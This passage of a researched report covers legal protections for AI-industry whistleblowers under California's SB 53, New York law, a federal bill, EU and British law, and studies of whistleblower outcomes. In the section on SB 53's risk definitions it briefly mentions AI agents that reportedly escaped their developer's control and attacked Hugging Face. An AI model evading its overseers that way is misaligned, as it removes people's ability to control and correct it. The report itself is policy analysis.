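It isn't clear how many people this covers, and a court may have to decide. LawAI points out that everyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for preventing the theft of model weights, so a broad reading could include a large share of the staff. A narrow reading might include only the few members of the safety team who work on catastrophic risks. The definition excludes contractors on any reading, although AI companies often hire them to attack models in search of weaknesses.

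Other employees also gain protection, because California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a violation, and SB 53 created new violations to report. A large developer now breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own published safety framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Any frontier developer breaks it by failing to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety policy had usually broken no law. Making that illegal may be the act's most useful effect, because an employee can prove that her company skipped a test far more easily than she can prove that a catastrophe is coming.

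### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

A covered employee who reports a danger must have reasonable cause to believe that it is "specific and substantial" and results from a catastrophic risk. The act defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, in which the model does one of three things:

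1. gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
3. evades the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude many dangers, including any that threatens only 49 people. The clause does not protect an employee who believes that a chatbot encourages teenagers to harm themselves, however many might die, because each death would be a separate incident. LawAI notes that the clause also excludes cyberattacks in which a person directs the model, whatever their scale. The Pinto fire in Indiana killed three people, so a similar rule for cars would not have protected a Ford engineer who warned of such a crash.

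The San Francisco Public Press, a non-profit newsroom that investigated the act's history, went further and reported that the act protects most warnings only after someone has been hurt. That seems to be a misreading. Three of the four types of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but the list of incidents determines which employees are covered, not what they may report. A covered employee may report a catastrophic risk even if no one has died.

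Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that backed an early draft, told the newsroom that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause. This also overstates the problem, because the act requires reasonable cause, not proof. But an employee has to decide whether to speak before any judge has explained how likely a "material" risk must be. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits the third category, since OpenAI's agents had escaped its control, but the known damage was far below a billion dollars. An employee who had warned of it in June would have had to argue that such agents could do much more damage than that.

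### Whom to tell, and what the company must do

The act's whistleblower section, as reproduced by FindLaw, protects reports to the state attorney general, a "federal authority", anyone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The act doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI doubts that the term includes members of Congress.

An employee may meet every condition in the act and keep her job, yet no official may be able to stop the release she warned about. Employees report dangers to California's attorney general, who has no clear power to step in unless somebody has broken a law. Companies report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour either.

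A large developer must provide a reasonable way for covered employees to report anonymously within the company. It must update the person who made a report every month on what it has found and done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

The quarterly rule could matter most. Roger Boisjoly's memo about the shuttle's seals stopped with managers at Morton Thiokol. Under a rule like this, a warning sent through the channel has to reach the board. Directors can still ignore it, as Ranbaxy's did, but they can't later claim that nobody told them.

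The act doesn't define a "reasonable" process, so a company could let its own lawyers run the channel. It also doesn't forbid the company from trying to work out who sent a report, which may be easy if only a few dozen people can use the channel. An employee may use the channel if she believes *in good faith* that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has *reasonable cause* for that belief. Someone who is sincere but careless can therefore use the channel correctly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under the act when the company fires her.

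### What happens after retaliation

The contributing-factor test applies when an employee sues under SB 53, and she can recover her legal fees if she wins. She can also ask a judge for an injunction, for example to keep her in her job while the case continues. To get one, she needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the act, and the judge must consider how her treatment might frighten her colleagues. The injunction stays in force if the company appeals. John Barnett waited seven years to give evidence against Boeing under the aviation law, so a remedy that works within weeks would be a large improvement.

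The act also forbids a frontier developer to make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making these reports. The developer must inform every covered employee of their rights, either by posting notices at work or in writing once a year. But the act doesn't mention equity, which OpenAI had used as a threat in its exit contracts. The state can fine a developer at most $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking the act's other rules. For a company with revenue above $500 million, an employee's lawsuit is a much bigger threat than the fine.

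Outsiders cannot easily tell how often employees have used SB 53 in its first year, because reports to the attorney general and through company channels are private. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised totals each year.

### New York relies on an older law

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025. It takes effect in January 2027 and, like SB 53, requires developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report incidents. It has no whistleblower section. According to the San Francisco Public Press, New York will rely on the danger standard in its existing labour law.

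This leaves AI employees in New York better off. The older law covers contractors and former employees, applies whether or not someone works on safety, and has no minimum number of deaths. A model tester on a short contract in Manhattan can be protected for reporting a danger when a permanent engineer in San Francisco would not be. But most of the leading American developers have their headquarters in California, so the older law covers fewer of the people who see the test results.

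### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would give employees nationwide a rule closer to New York's. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would cover current and former employees and contractors of any business that develops, deploys or uses AI, so it would protect a nurse who reports a faulty diagnostic program as well as a researcher at OpenAI.

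They could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let somebody steal state-of-the-art AI technology, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill would protect reports to supervisors, colleagues with the power to act, regulators, law enforcement agencies and any member of Congress. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current proposals, partly because the same danger standard has applied to federal employees for decades and courts have not interpreted it as requiring a catastrophe to happen first.

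An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor. If the department hadn't decided within 180 days, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and her legal costs.

The bill allows up to six years for a lawsuit, but an employee has to go to the Department of Labor first, under the procedures of the aviation law, AIR21, which include a 90-day limit. A court might well hold that this limit applies, and an employee who had read only about the six years could miss it.

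The bill would override any contract that waives these rights, including an agreement to take disputes to arbitration, a private hearing that usually replaces a trial. Employment contracts often include such agreements, which keep the accusation and the evidence out of public view.

### "Failure to appropriately respond"

The most disputed words in Grassley's bill are in its danger standard. The law for federal employees protects reports of a danger, while the bill protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to one. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a set of amendments proposed by two non-profits, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) ask Congress to delete that phrase. They argue that an employee would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. They also argue that nobody knows what an appropriate response is, and that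 a company could defend itself by pointing to almost anything it had done.

The bill also protects anyone who *reasonably believes* she is reporting such a failure, so she can be wrong about the company's response and still be protected. This makes the wording less harsh than it first looks. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring would have had a good argument for protection once they were told that the tests had to go ahead anyway.

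When an employee first tells her manager about a danger that nobody else has noticed, the company hasn't yet had a chance to respond, so it can't have failed to. Read literally, the bill would protect her second report better than her first. A judge might avoid that result, since Congress plainly wants people to speak up early. But it would be simpler to delete the phrase about failing to respond, and the words "substantial and specific" would still exclude trivial complaints.

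### The proposed amendments

Gitau and colleagues support the bill, and in July 2026 they published amendments meant to strengthen it. Several of the amendments address features of the AI industry that older whistleblower laws didn't have to cover.

One amendment would protect outside evaluators, along with anyone else to whom a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. A researcher at METR, for example, may see that a developer has reported only its favourable test results. She works for METR, which often tests models under unpaid partnerships, and is neither an employee nor a contractor of the developer. Federal law already protects some workers who are not employed by the company they report. Congress extended protection to employees of federal contractors and subcontractors in 2013, and the Supreme Court held in 2014 that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects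 employees of a public company's contractors.

A company that retaliates against an evaluator is most likely to take away her access, not her job. Double back pay would not help her, so courts would need the power to order the company to restore her access. Companies could also respond to this amendment by admitting fewer evaluators. Because they mostly admit evaluators voluntarily, the amendment might work best alongside a law that requires outside testing.

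Another amendment would add equity to back pay. In self-reported data, the median pay of an engineer at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. If she were out of work for a year, she would receive roughly $480,000 to $620,000 if she recovered twice her cash pay, and about $1.1 million if equity were counted too. At present she cannot be sure how a judge would treat unvested shares, and one California court has held that stock options are not wages.

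Many AI researchers are foreigners whose right to stay in the United States depends on their employer. Someone on an H-1B visa, the most common kind, generally has 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave the country, while a retaliation case can take years. The amendment would treat withdrawing sponsorship because of a disclosure as retaliation. A worker with credible evidence of it could stay and work for up to two years, and longer if the case was still pending.

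The authors would also:

- cover violations of state AI laws such as SB 53, which the bill leaves out;
- presume retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a disclosure, unless it can show otherwise, as California has done since 2024;
- forbid companies to discourage disclosures through their contracts, following the SEC's Rule 21F-17, instead of only refusing to enforce those contracts afterwards;
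- let judges order a company to keep an employee in her job during the case;
- fine companies up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue for each violation.

The last of these would expose Meta to a fine of up to $2 billion for dismissing one person. California's $10,000 is far too low, but Congress is unlikely to accept a fine as high as $2 billion.

The boldest amendment would protect some disclosures to the public. An employee could go to the press or publish her concern herself if official channels had failed to act within a reasonable time, if she reasonably believed the danger was imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believed that using those channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. The amendment would not protect disclosures of classified information. The first condition closely follows Richard De George's rule that an employee should try everyone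 inside first. The last condition is much looser, because an employee who distrusts her company could often say that she expected retaliation.

### The trade-secrets objection

Companies fear that employees would use such laws to expose their technology, and this fear shaped SB 53. Early drafts protected contractors, board members and every employee. Between September 2 and 5, 2025, shortly before the legislature passed the bill, amendments narrowed the protections to covered employees and catastrophic risks. When the San Francisco Public Press asked State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, about the change, he said he couldn't recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved.

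Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, told the newsroom that AI companies had raised concerns about the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. He argued that if too many people had protection, many more might use it unfairly, so the group had sought a balance between protecting the public and protecting trade secrets.

The objection is reasonable for reports to a newspaper, because a leaked training method can't be made secret again and a competitor in another country could use it within days. It is much weaker for reports to a manager, who may already know the secret, or to an attorney general. SB 53 protects only those kinds of report, so trade secrets don't explain very well why the law excludes an engineer on the product team, or why the danger must threaten more than 50 people.

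The newsroom's comparison is too hard on California in one respect, the protection of reports about danger. It found SB 53 weaker on every key measure than the whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways, which it says cover any safety hazard. The vehicle law does protect reports of defects, but the aviation law, AIR21, protects only reports of violations, and SB 53's danger clause, though limited, goes further than that.

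The federal trade-secret immunity does not cover reports of dangers that break no law, and Grassley's bill might not close that gap. The bill protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure, and a company could argue that revealing its secrets to report such a danger was unlawful. Congress could settle this by extending the immunity to confidential reports of danger.

### Where the federal proposals stand

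The Senate referred Grassley's bill to its committee on health, education, labour and pensions on the day he introduced it, and Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a bill-tracking page, showed no further action as of June 2026. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored a bill of the same name in the House, which went to the education and workforce committee, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The legislation has made little progress despite endorsements from 22 whistleblower and AI groups, which the Senate Judiciary Committee announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

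In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators from the two chambers had agreed. It said the text was based on the version the committee had approved on June 16 and the one the House had passed in July. The full Senate apparently never voted on its own version, so the protections will become law this way only if the negotiators included them.

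The third proposal is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published in June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists whistleblower protections among the provisions the draft takes from earlier bipartisan bills. In return, the draft would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an accompanying document named the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois among those the draft would replace with a federal standard.

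In July the sponsors introduced part of that draft as the FRONTIER Act, with the override but without the whistleblower protections. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that employees would have no way to report violations of the new rules. If Congress had passed that version, it might have overridden the rules in SB 53 whose violations California employees could report, and given those employees nothing in exchange.

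Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and members of Congress have proposed two stricter bills, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a federal regulator with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Such a regulator would also give whistleblowers an official who can act on a warning, which they lack in California. But any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, which the Democrats will control.

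### The European Union and Britain

AI companies also employ researchers in Dublin, Paris and London, where the law protects whistleblowers better in some ways. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 sets minimum protections that every member state must put into its own law. The EU's AI Act extends these protections to people who report breaches of that act, and the extension took effect on August 2, 2026.

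The directive protects employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, job applicants and people who work for a company's suppliers. It also covers colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a whistleblower's report. LawAI contrasts this with SB 53, which doesn't cover family members, and notes that couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI. Under the directive, an employee has to show that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, but not that the report contributed to the harm. The company then has to prove that it had another good reason for its actions.

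The directive uses a violation standard, but it counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as well as conduct that breaks one. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. An employee who reports that such a company is ignoring a grave danger is therefore probably reporting a breach of the act.

She may report inside the company or go straight to the authorities. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, opened an online tool for receiving such reports. People can use it anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can reply and ask questions without learning who they are. Gitau and colleagues call it the world's first whistleblowing channel specialising in AI, though one of them, Karl Koch, advised the office while it developed its policy. A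 researcher in San Francisco can also use the tool, but if an American company then fires her in California, European employment law is unlikely to help.

The directive also protects disclosure to the public when the authorities haven't taken appropriate action in time, when the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or when going to the authorities would risk retaliation or have little chance of success. Gitau and colleagues propose similar protections for the United States, so Congress would have a working model to copy.

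Britain never had to adopt the directive, because it had left the EU before the deadline. Staff in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, depend on the Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998. Under the act, a worker may report that even one person's health or safety is likely to be endangered, if she reasonably believes this and that reporting it is in the public interest. She may also report a breach of a legal obligation, including one under another country's law, so a London engineer can report that her employer is breaking SB 53.

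The act protects a report to the employer most readily. For reports outside the company, the government keeps a list of "prescribed persons", mainly regulators, each covering particular subjects. The list includes bodies for privacy, workplace safety and competition, but Britain has no regulator with general responsibility for the safety of AI models, so an engineer may struggle to find the right one. The act sets stricter conditions for telling anyone else, such as a journalist. She must believe that the information is substantially true and must not act for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in the circumstances. In most cases she must also have already told her employer or a regulator, or have good reason to fear punishment or the destruction of evidence. The act relaxes this last requirement if the failure is exceptionally serious.

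In Britain, a contract can't prevent a protected disclosure, and compensation for being dismissed over one is uncapped. A dismissed worker can also ask a tribunal to continue her pay until the hearing, if she applies within seven days. But to win an unfair dismissal claim on this ground, she must normally persuade the tribunal that the disclosure was the main reason for her dismissal, which is a much harder test than those in California or the EU.

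### A misreported test

Suppose an engineer at a large developer in San Francisco works on the systems that run model tests. She sees that a new model gave expert-level help with a biological weapon in 30 of 100 trials. The company publishes a safety report that gives the number as 3, and releases the model.

She isn't on the safety team, so she may not be a covered employee protected by the danger clause in SB 53. But California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation, and the false number probably is one, because SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The company might reply that someone made an honest mistake, since the act excuses statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. Although that could spare the company a penalty, she would still be protected as long as she had reasonable cause to suspect a violation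 when she reported it.

She can tell her manager or the attorney general. To prove her case, she will want to copy the test logs, which are probably trade secrets. The federal immunity allows her to give them in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. Going to a lawyer first is sensible, because she could lose her job if she chose the wrong recipient.

If instead the published number is correct and the company releases the model anyway because its own framework permits this, there may be no violation to report. A covered employee could still use the danger clause, since help with a biological weapon is the first item on the act's list, but the engineer in this example might have no protection. In New York she would have a good claim under the state's danger standard. Under Grassley's bill she could report the release as a failure to respond to the danger, and the company would answer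 that following its published framework was the appropriate response.

If she were a contractor, California would probably not protect her even in the first version, where the company lied. New York, the EU and Britain would. Grassley's bill would too, if she could point to the danger as well as the lie, because the lie breaches SB 53, a state law, and the bill doesn't cover violations of state law.

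The table shows where an employee would be protected if she reported the false number. "Conditional" means she must meet the directive's or the British act's extra conditions for going outside the usual channels.

| Whom she tells | California | New York | Federal bill (not yet law) | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A state attorney general | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Conditional | Conditional |
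| A member of Congress | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Conditional | Conditional |
| An outside safety group | No | No | No | Conditional | Conditional |
| A newspaper | No | No | No | Conditional | Conditional |

The first "unclear" is there because the federal bill protects reports to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without saying whether that includes state agencies. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to name state attorneys general. A California employee who testifies about a violation to a congressional inquiry should be safe, because the state's general law protects employees who give evidence to a public body conducting an inquiry. A private call to a senator's office is riskier. An employee in Dublin or London would normally go to a European or British authority, not an American one.

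The outside safety group is the hardest recipient to fit into the European directive. The directive sets extra conditions for making information public, and a confidential message to a group of experts doesn't clearly count as that. An engineer in Dublin might therefore have a stronger claim if she published a test result than if she privately asked METR whether it was worrying.

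## What studies of many whistleblowers have found

Researchers have collected hundreds or thousands of cases to test two assumptions about whistleblower laws. Supporters assume that legal protection makes employees more willing to speak, and critics assume that rewards attract people with weak claims. Jeffrey Wigand, Dinesh Thakur and Frances Haugen can't settle either question, because they became famous because their cases were unusual. Each had strong evidence against a large company and eventually found someone who would listen. Most of the researchers study fraud, which leaves court records.

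### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied who first revealed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, dropped those that judges dismissed or companies settled for less than $3 million, and read about 800 news articles on each of the rest. They credited whoever first revealed the alleged fraud, even if someone else became known for it. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the Enron whistleblower.

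Companies revealed about 30 per cent of the frauds themselves, mostly after a change of management or a financial crisis. Of the other 152, employees exposed 17 per cent, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed about 15 per cent, journalists and industry regulators 13 per cent each, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent. These figures may understate employees' role, because the researchers would have credited a journalist for a story that began with an employee's secret tip.

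Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The government pays many medical bills, so health-care employees can often bring qui tam suits and share the money recovered. The researchers tested two other explanations, that employees speak up more in any regulated industry and that flatter hierarchies let more of them see misconduct, but the difference remained. However, the percentages imply that the sample included fewer than two dozen health-care frauds, so the result depends on a few people.

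Stronger legal protection did not visibly increase employees' share of the exposures, which fell from 18 to 13 per cent after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened protection for employees of listed companies. Employees may still have exposed as many frauds as before, because auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 per cent in the same period. The sample also ended only about two years after the act passed, so it would not show any later effect.

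### What happens to people who report

Dyck and colleagues could identify 17 of the employees by name. Of these, 82 per cent said that their company had fired them, pushed them into resigning or significantly changed their responsibilities.

Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, studied people in much the same position as Thakur. They identified 42 whistleblowers in 17 qui tam cases that drug makers had settled between 2001 and 2009, and interviewed 26 of them. Twenty-two were insiders who had worked for the company they accused, and 18 of these described pressure from the company, such as threats, dismissal or a worse sales territory. Four people said the company had offered them promotion or money to drop the matter. At least eight insiders suffered devastating financial losses. Thirteen interviewees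 reported stress-related illnesses, including shingles and panic attacks.

All 26 insiders eventually received money, with a median of $3 million after taxes and legal fees. But the cases took almost five years on average, and only two of the insiders still worked in the drug industry afterwards. Most felt the money had not been worth what they went through, although 22 still thought they had done something important.

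Sixteen of the 22 insiders interviewed first noticed the wrongdoing after they joined the company or moved to a new position in it, perhaps because they had not yet come to think of the practice as normal.

A much larger study suggests milder retaliation. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, examined more than 5,000 qui tam suits filed between 1994 and 2012, including many that failed. In more than a third of cases, employees alleged that the company had fired them, and in about 16 per cent that it had harassed them. They reported no retaliation in 21 per cent, so about four in five reported some, close to the share in both smaller studies. All three figures come from the whistleblowers themselves, and someone suing a company has a reason to describe its behaviour as retaliation.

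Their careers recovered better than the drug-industry interviews suggest. Dey and colleagues found 89 of the whistleblowers on a professional networking site. On average, these whistleblowers had a new job within about a year, and 52 per cent moved to a job at least as good as the old one. The researchers also used public records to compare whistleblowers with colleagues of the same sex and similar age who held similar jobs at the same company. The whistleblowers' income was 7 to 9 per cent lower, even ten years later, but their divorce rates were not meaningfully different.

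The income figure probably understates the damage. The researchers did not have salary data, so they used the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived. Someone who lost half his pay but kept his house would show no loss. People whose careers collapsed may also be less likely to keep an online profile.

Kesselheim and colleagues probably heard from people with unusually hard experiences. Fourteen of their 22 insiders had helped the investigation, for example by copying files or secretly recording colleagues, and a drug company might hesitate to hire someone known for that. An employee who blows the whistle will probably face retaliation and a lasting loss of income, which is usually survivable but sometimes ruinous.

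### Whether employees tell the company first

Eighteen of the 22 drug-industry insiders first complained to their superiors, filed an internal report, or both. Managers dismissed the complaints of 12 of them and told them to do their jobs. AIWI, the AI whistleblowing non-profit, reviewed well-known cases in AI and technology and found that in most of them, the employee likewise raised the concern internally and went outside after that failed.

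However, *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019), an earlier version of the large qui tam study, found that whistleblowers had reported internally in only half of the cases. This figure is probably closer to the truth for fraud suits in general, since the sample doesn't depend on who became famous or won. It may still be somewhat low, because a complaint needn't mention every conversation the whistleblower had with a manager.

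Employees were less likely to report internally at companies with weaker governance, and those companies were less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. Many of the employees who didn't report internally may therefore have judged their employers correctly. This is a reason not to make internal reporting a strict condition of legal protection.

A company that receives many internal reports might be listening well, or it might have many problems. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, which runs reporting hotlines. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, the researchers considered a system more active if more employees used it, they gave more detail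 and managers followed up more often.

Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, found that companies with more active internal whistleblowing systems faced fewer lawsuits. An increase in use of one standard deviation, a measure of how much use varied between companies, was associated with about 7 per cent fewer lawsuits and 20 per cent less paid in settlements over the next three years.

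The study doesn't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because a well-run company may both encourage reports and treat people decently. The reports also concerned matters such as theft, harassment and accounting, which are often easy for a manager to fix. A warning that the main product is dangerous is much harder to deal with. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that an AI company with many internal reports is worse than its competitors.

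### Whether rewards attract weak claims

Dey and colleagues tested this using three American appeals court rulings made between 1994 and 2012. Each appeals court covers a different part of the country, so the rulings made qui tam suits more rewarding in some regions but not in others. The researchers compared how suits changed in the affected regions with how they changed elsewhere. The difference is a fair estimate of the effect of the higher rewards, as long as suits would otherwise have changed in similar ways across the regions.

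Higher rewards brought 6.9 per cent more suits, and the extra suits do not seem to have been mostly weak. The government investigated for 36.5 per cent longer on average, and the shares of suits that it joined and that ended in a settlement each rose by about 3 per cent. If most of the extra suits had been weak, the government should have dismissed them quickly and joined a smaller share of the total. The share of whistleblowers who had first reported internally did not fall.

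This is the best evidence available, and it goes against the critics. But it concerns fairly small changes to an existing reward. A reward in an industry that has never had one could attract a different mix of people. Many qui tam suits also fail whatever the reward. Only 30 per cent of those in the 2019 version of the study ended in a settlement. Partly for this reason, the average whistleblower could expect only about $140,000, compared with a median of $3 million among the successful drug-industry whistleblowers.

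Rewards may also prevent some misconduct. Lee found, according to Chicago Booth, that companies exposed to state laws modelled on the False Claims Act were 7 per cent less likely to commit accounting fraud. The SEC's reward programme had a similar effect. Studies that count whistleblowers do not capture the frauds that rewards prevent.

Very large rewards, however, could leave defects unfixed. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a mathematical model by two accounting researchers, Zheng and Nan. In the model, a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who could either fix it or report it to the authorities. With a moderate reward, the manager tells the worker. If the reward is too large, the manager keeps quiet for fear that the worker will report the defect, and nobody fixes it. The model doesn't show how large the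 reward would have to be, but the behaviour is realistic. After Haugen's disclosures, Meta made some of its internal safety discussions private, though no reward was involved.

### Complaints to the Department of Labor

An employee who suffers retaliation may have a right to compensation that is hard to use in practice. OSHA's figures show that it closed 3,649 retaliation cases in fiscal year 2023. It upheld 23 (0.6 per cent) and dismissed 2,154 (59 per cent), while 868 ended in a settlement. Workers withdrew 562 and moved 42 to federal court. In 2014 the agency upheld 64 of 3,271 complaints, about 2 per cent, according to the National Law Review's *OSHA Sets Record Whistleblower Investigations*.

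About three-quarters of these complaints involve ordinary workplace safety. The table totals the results from 2018 to 2023 for the laws most relevant to dangerous products. Workers withdrew the remaining complaints or took them to court.

| Law | Complaints closed | Upheld | Settled | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation (AIR21) | 484 | 13 | 81 | 330 |
| Food | 376 | 2 | 73 | 233 |
| Vehicles (MAP-21) | 33 | 0 | 8 | 18 |
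| Consumer products | 25 | 0 | 3 | 18 |
| All laws OSHA enforces | 19,003 | 203 | 4,570 | 10,808 |

A low success rate doesn't mean that most complaints are false. Companies have the most reason to settle the strongest cases, and settled cases don't count as upheld. OSHA must also dismiss complaints that miss a deadline or involve a report the law doesn't cover. Sometimes a judge later disagrees with OSHA, as in the case of the Delta pilot Karlene Petitt.

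In six years, OSHA closed only 58 complaints from people who said they had suffered retaliation for reporting dangerous vehicles or consumer products, and it upheld none. There may be so few complaints because companies in these industries rarely retaliate, but it seems at least as likely that few employees report dangers, or that few know they can complain about retaliation.

OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025. The agency accepted 3,352 complaints for investigation in 2025, compared with an average of 3,027 a year from 2018 to 2023, according to Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*. It cut its backlog, and the average age of a pending case fell to 151 days, still well over the 60 days AIR21 allows.

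In its budget request for fiscal year 2027, OSHA proposed keeping only the workplace-safety whistleblower cases and moving enforcement of the other 24 laws, with 38 staff, to a new Office of Civil Rights. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI whistleblower bill would also send complaints to the Labor Department, OSHA's parent agency, so a small team that already covers airlines, food, cars and securities fraud might have to handle them too.

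### Surveys of AI employees

No published survey appears to show how many employees of frontier AI developers know and trust their company's reporting channels. AIWI and Coventry University have designed one for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its questions cover which concerns employees could raise, what would stop them and how their company evaluates reports. AIWI has promised a report but doesn't seem to have published any results.

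Such a survey is difficult to run. To protect the people who answer, AIWI doesn't record their internet addresses or require them to name their employer. Instead, it checks that they work for an AI company by including trivial questions that only an insider could answer. Some companies also dislike the attention, and one sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over an earlier campaign, Transformer reports.

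For now, the most direct evidence is AIWI's interviews with insiders. In *Call on AI Companies*, one insider admits not being well informed about the company's procedures and adds that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". An employee who fears that asking about the hotline will look suspicious is unlikely to use it.

Research on the wider AI industry suggests that silence about safety concerns is common. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study in which 82 per cent of AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns in meetings, out of fear for their reputations. This figure needs caution because "AI worker" can mean anyone from a researcher at a frontier developer to a programmer adding a chatbot to a shopping site, and because someone who stays silent in a meeting may speak to a manager afterwards. The University of Manchester's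 *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes interviews with engineers in technology, finance, chip-making and research. They could readily identify problems such as unfair automated decisions, but many lacked the authority, incentives or support to address them.

Even a large survey might make a company look better than it is. In *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (2026), researchers including Thilo Tamme and Andrej Levin studied a global consulting firm where employees rated aspects of their work and then discussed them with an AI interviewer. In 20 to 41 per cent of 44 sessions, an employee rated a subject favourably and then described a substantial concern about it. The range depends on what counts as a favourable rating. If most staff at an AI company rate its safety culture highly in a survey, the company could still be missing concerns of this kind.

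### Fraud, danger and the reports nobody made

Findings about fraud are a poor guide to reports of dangerous products. Fraud is illegal by definition, so laws that protect reports of violations cover it. It usually leaves financial records that an investigator can check, and it has a victim, such as the government or shareholders, who wants the money back. An employee who reports a danger can often offer only a probability, which other experts may dispute, and the product may be legal. The findings on rewards are the hardest to apply to AI, because a warning that prevents a disaster may leave no money to recover.

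These studies also all start with cases that came to light. To find out how many employees see wrongdoing and keep quiet, economists would need a list of the wrongdoing nobody reported. Dyck and colleagues later came close to making one by studying former clients of the auditing firm Arthur Andersen. When the firm collapsed in 2002, these companies had to hire new auditors, who looked at their accounts more closely than usual. From the number of frauds that then emerged, the economists estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light.

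Nobody has a similar estimate for dangerous products. Kris Hansen of 3M, who didn't believe PFOS was harmful, would not have appeared in any of these studies in 1999. Neither would her former boss, Jim Johnson, or the DuPont chemist who stopped bringing his work clothes home. The studies also leave out cases in which an engineer tells her manager about a defect and the manager fixes it. Whistleblowing might therefore look more common and more painful than it would if researchers could count everyone who noticed a problem.

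### An illustration: what a lower threshold does

Critics of a danger standard worry that it would bury regulators in mistaken reports. The invented numbers below show when they would be right.

Suppose that 1,000 employees of AI companies see something worrying at work in a given year. The danger is real in 100 cases, and the other 900 have a harmless explanation that the employee doesn't know. Most of the employees keep quiet under a violation standard because they can't name a law that the company has broken. More of them report under a danger standard, including many with weaker evidence.

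| Illustrative figures | Violation standard | Danger standard |
|---|---|---|
| Real dangers reported, out of 100 | 30 | 60 |
| Mistaken reports, out of 900 | 45 | 180 |
| Total reports | 75 | 240 |
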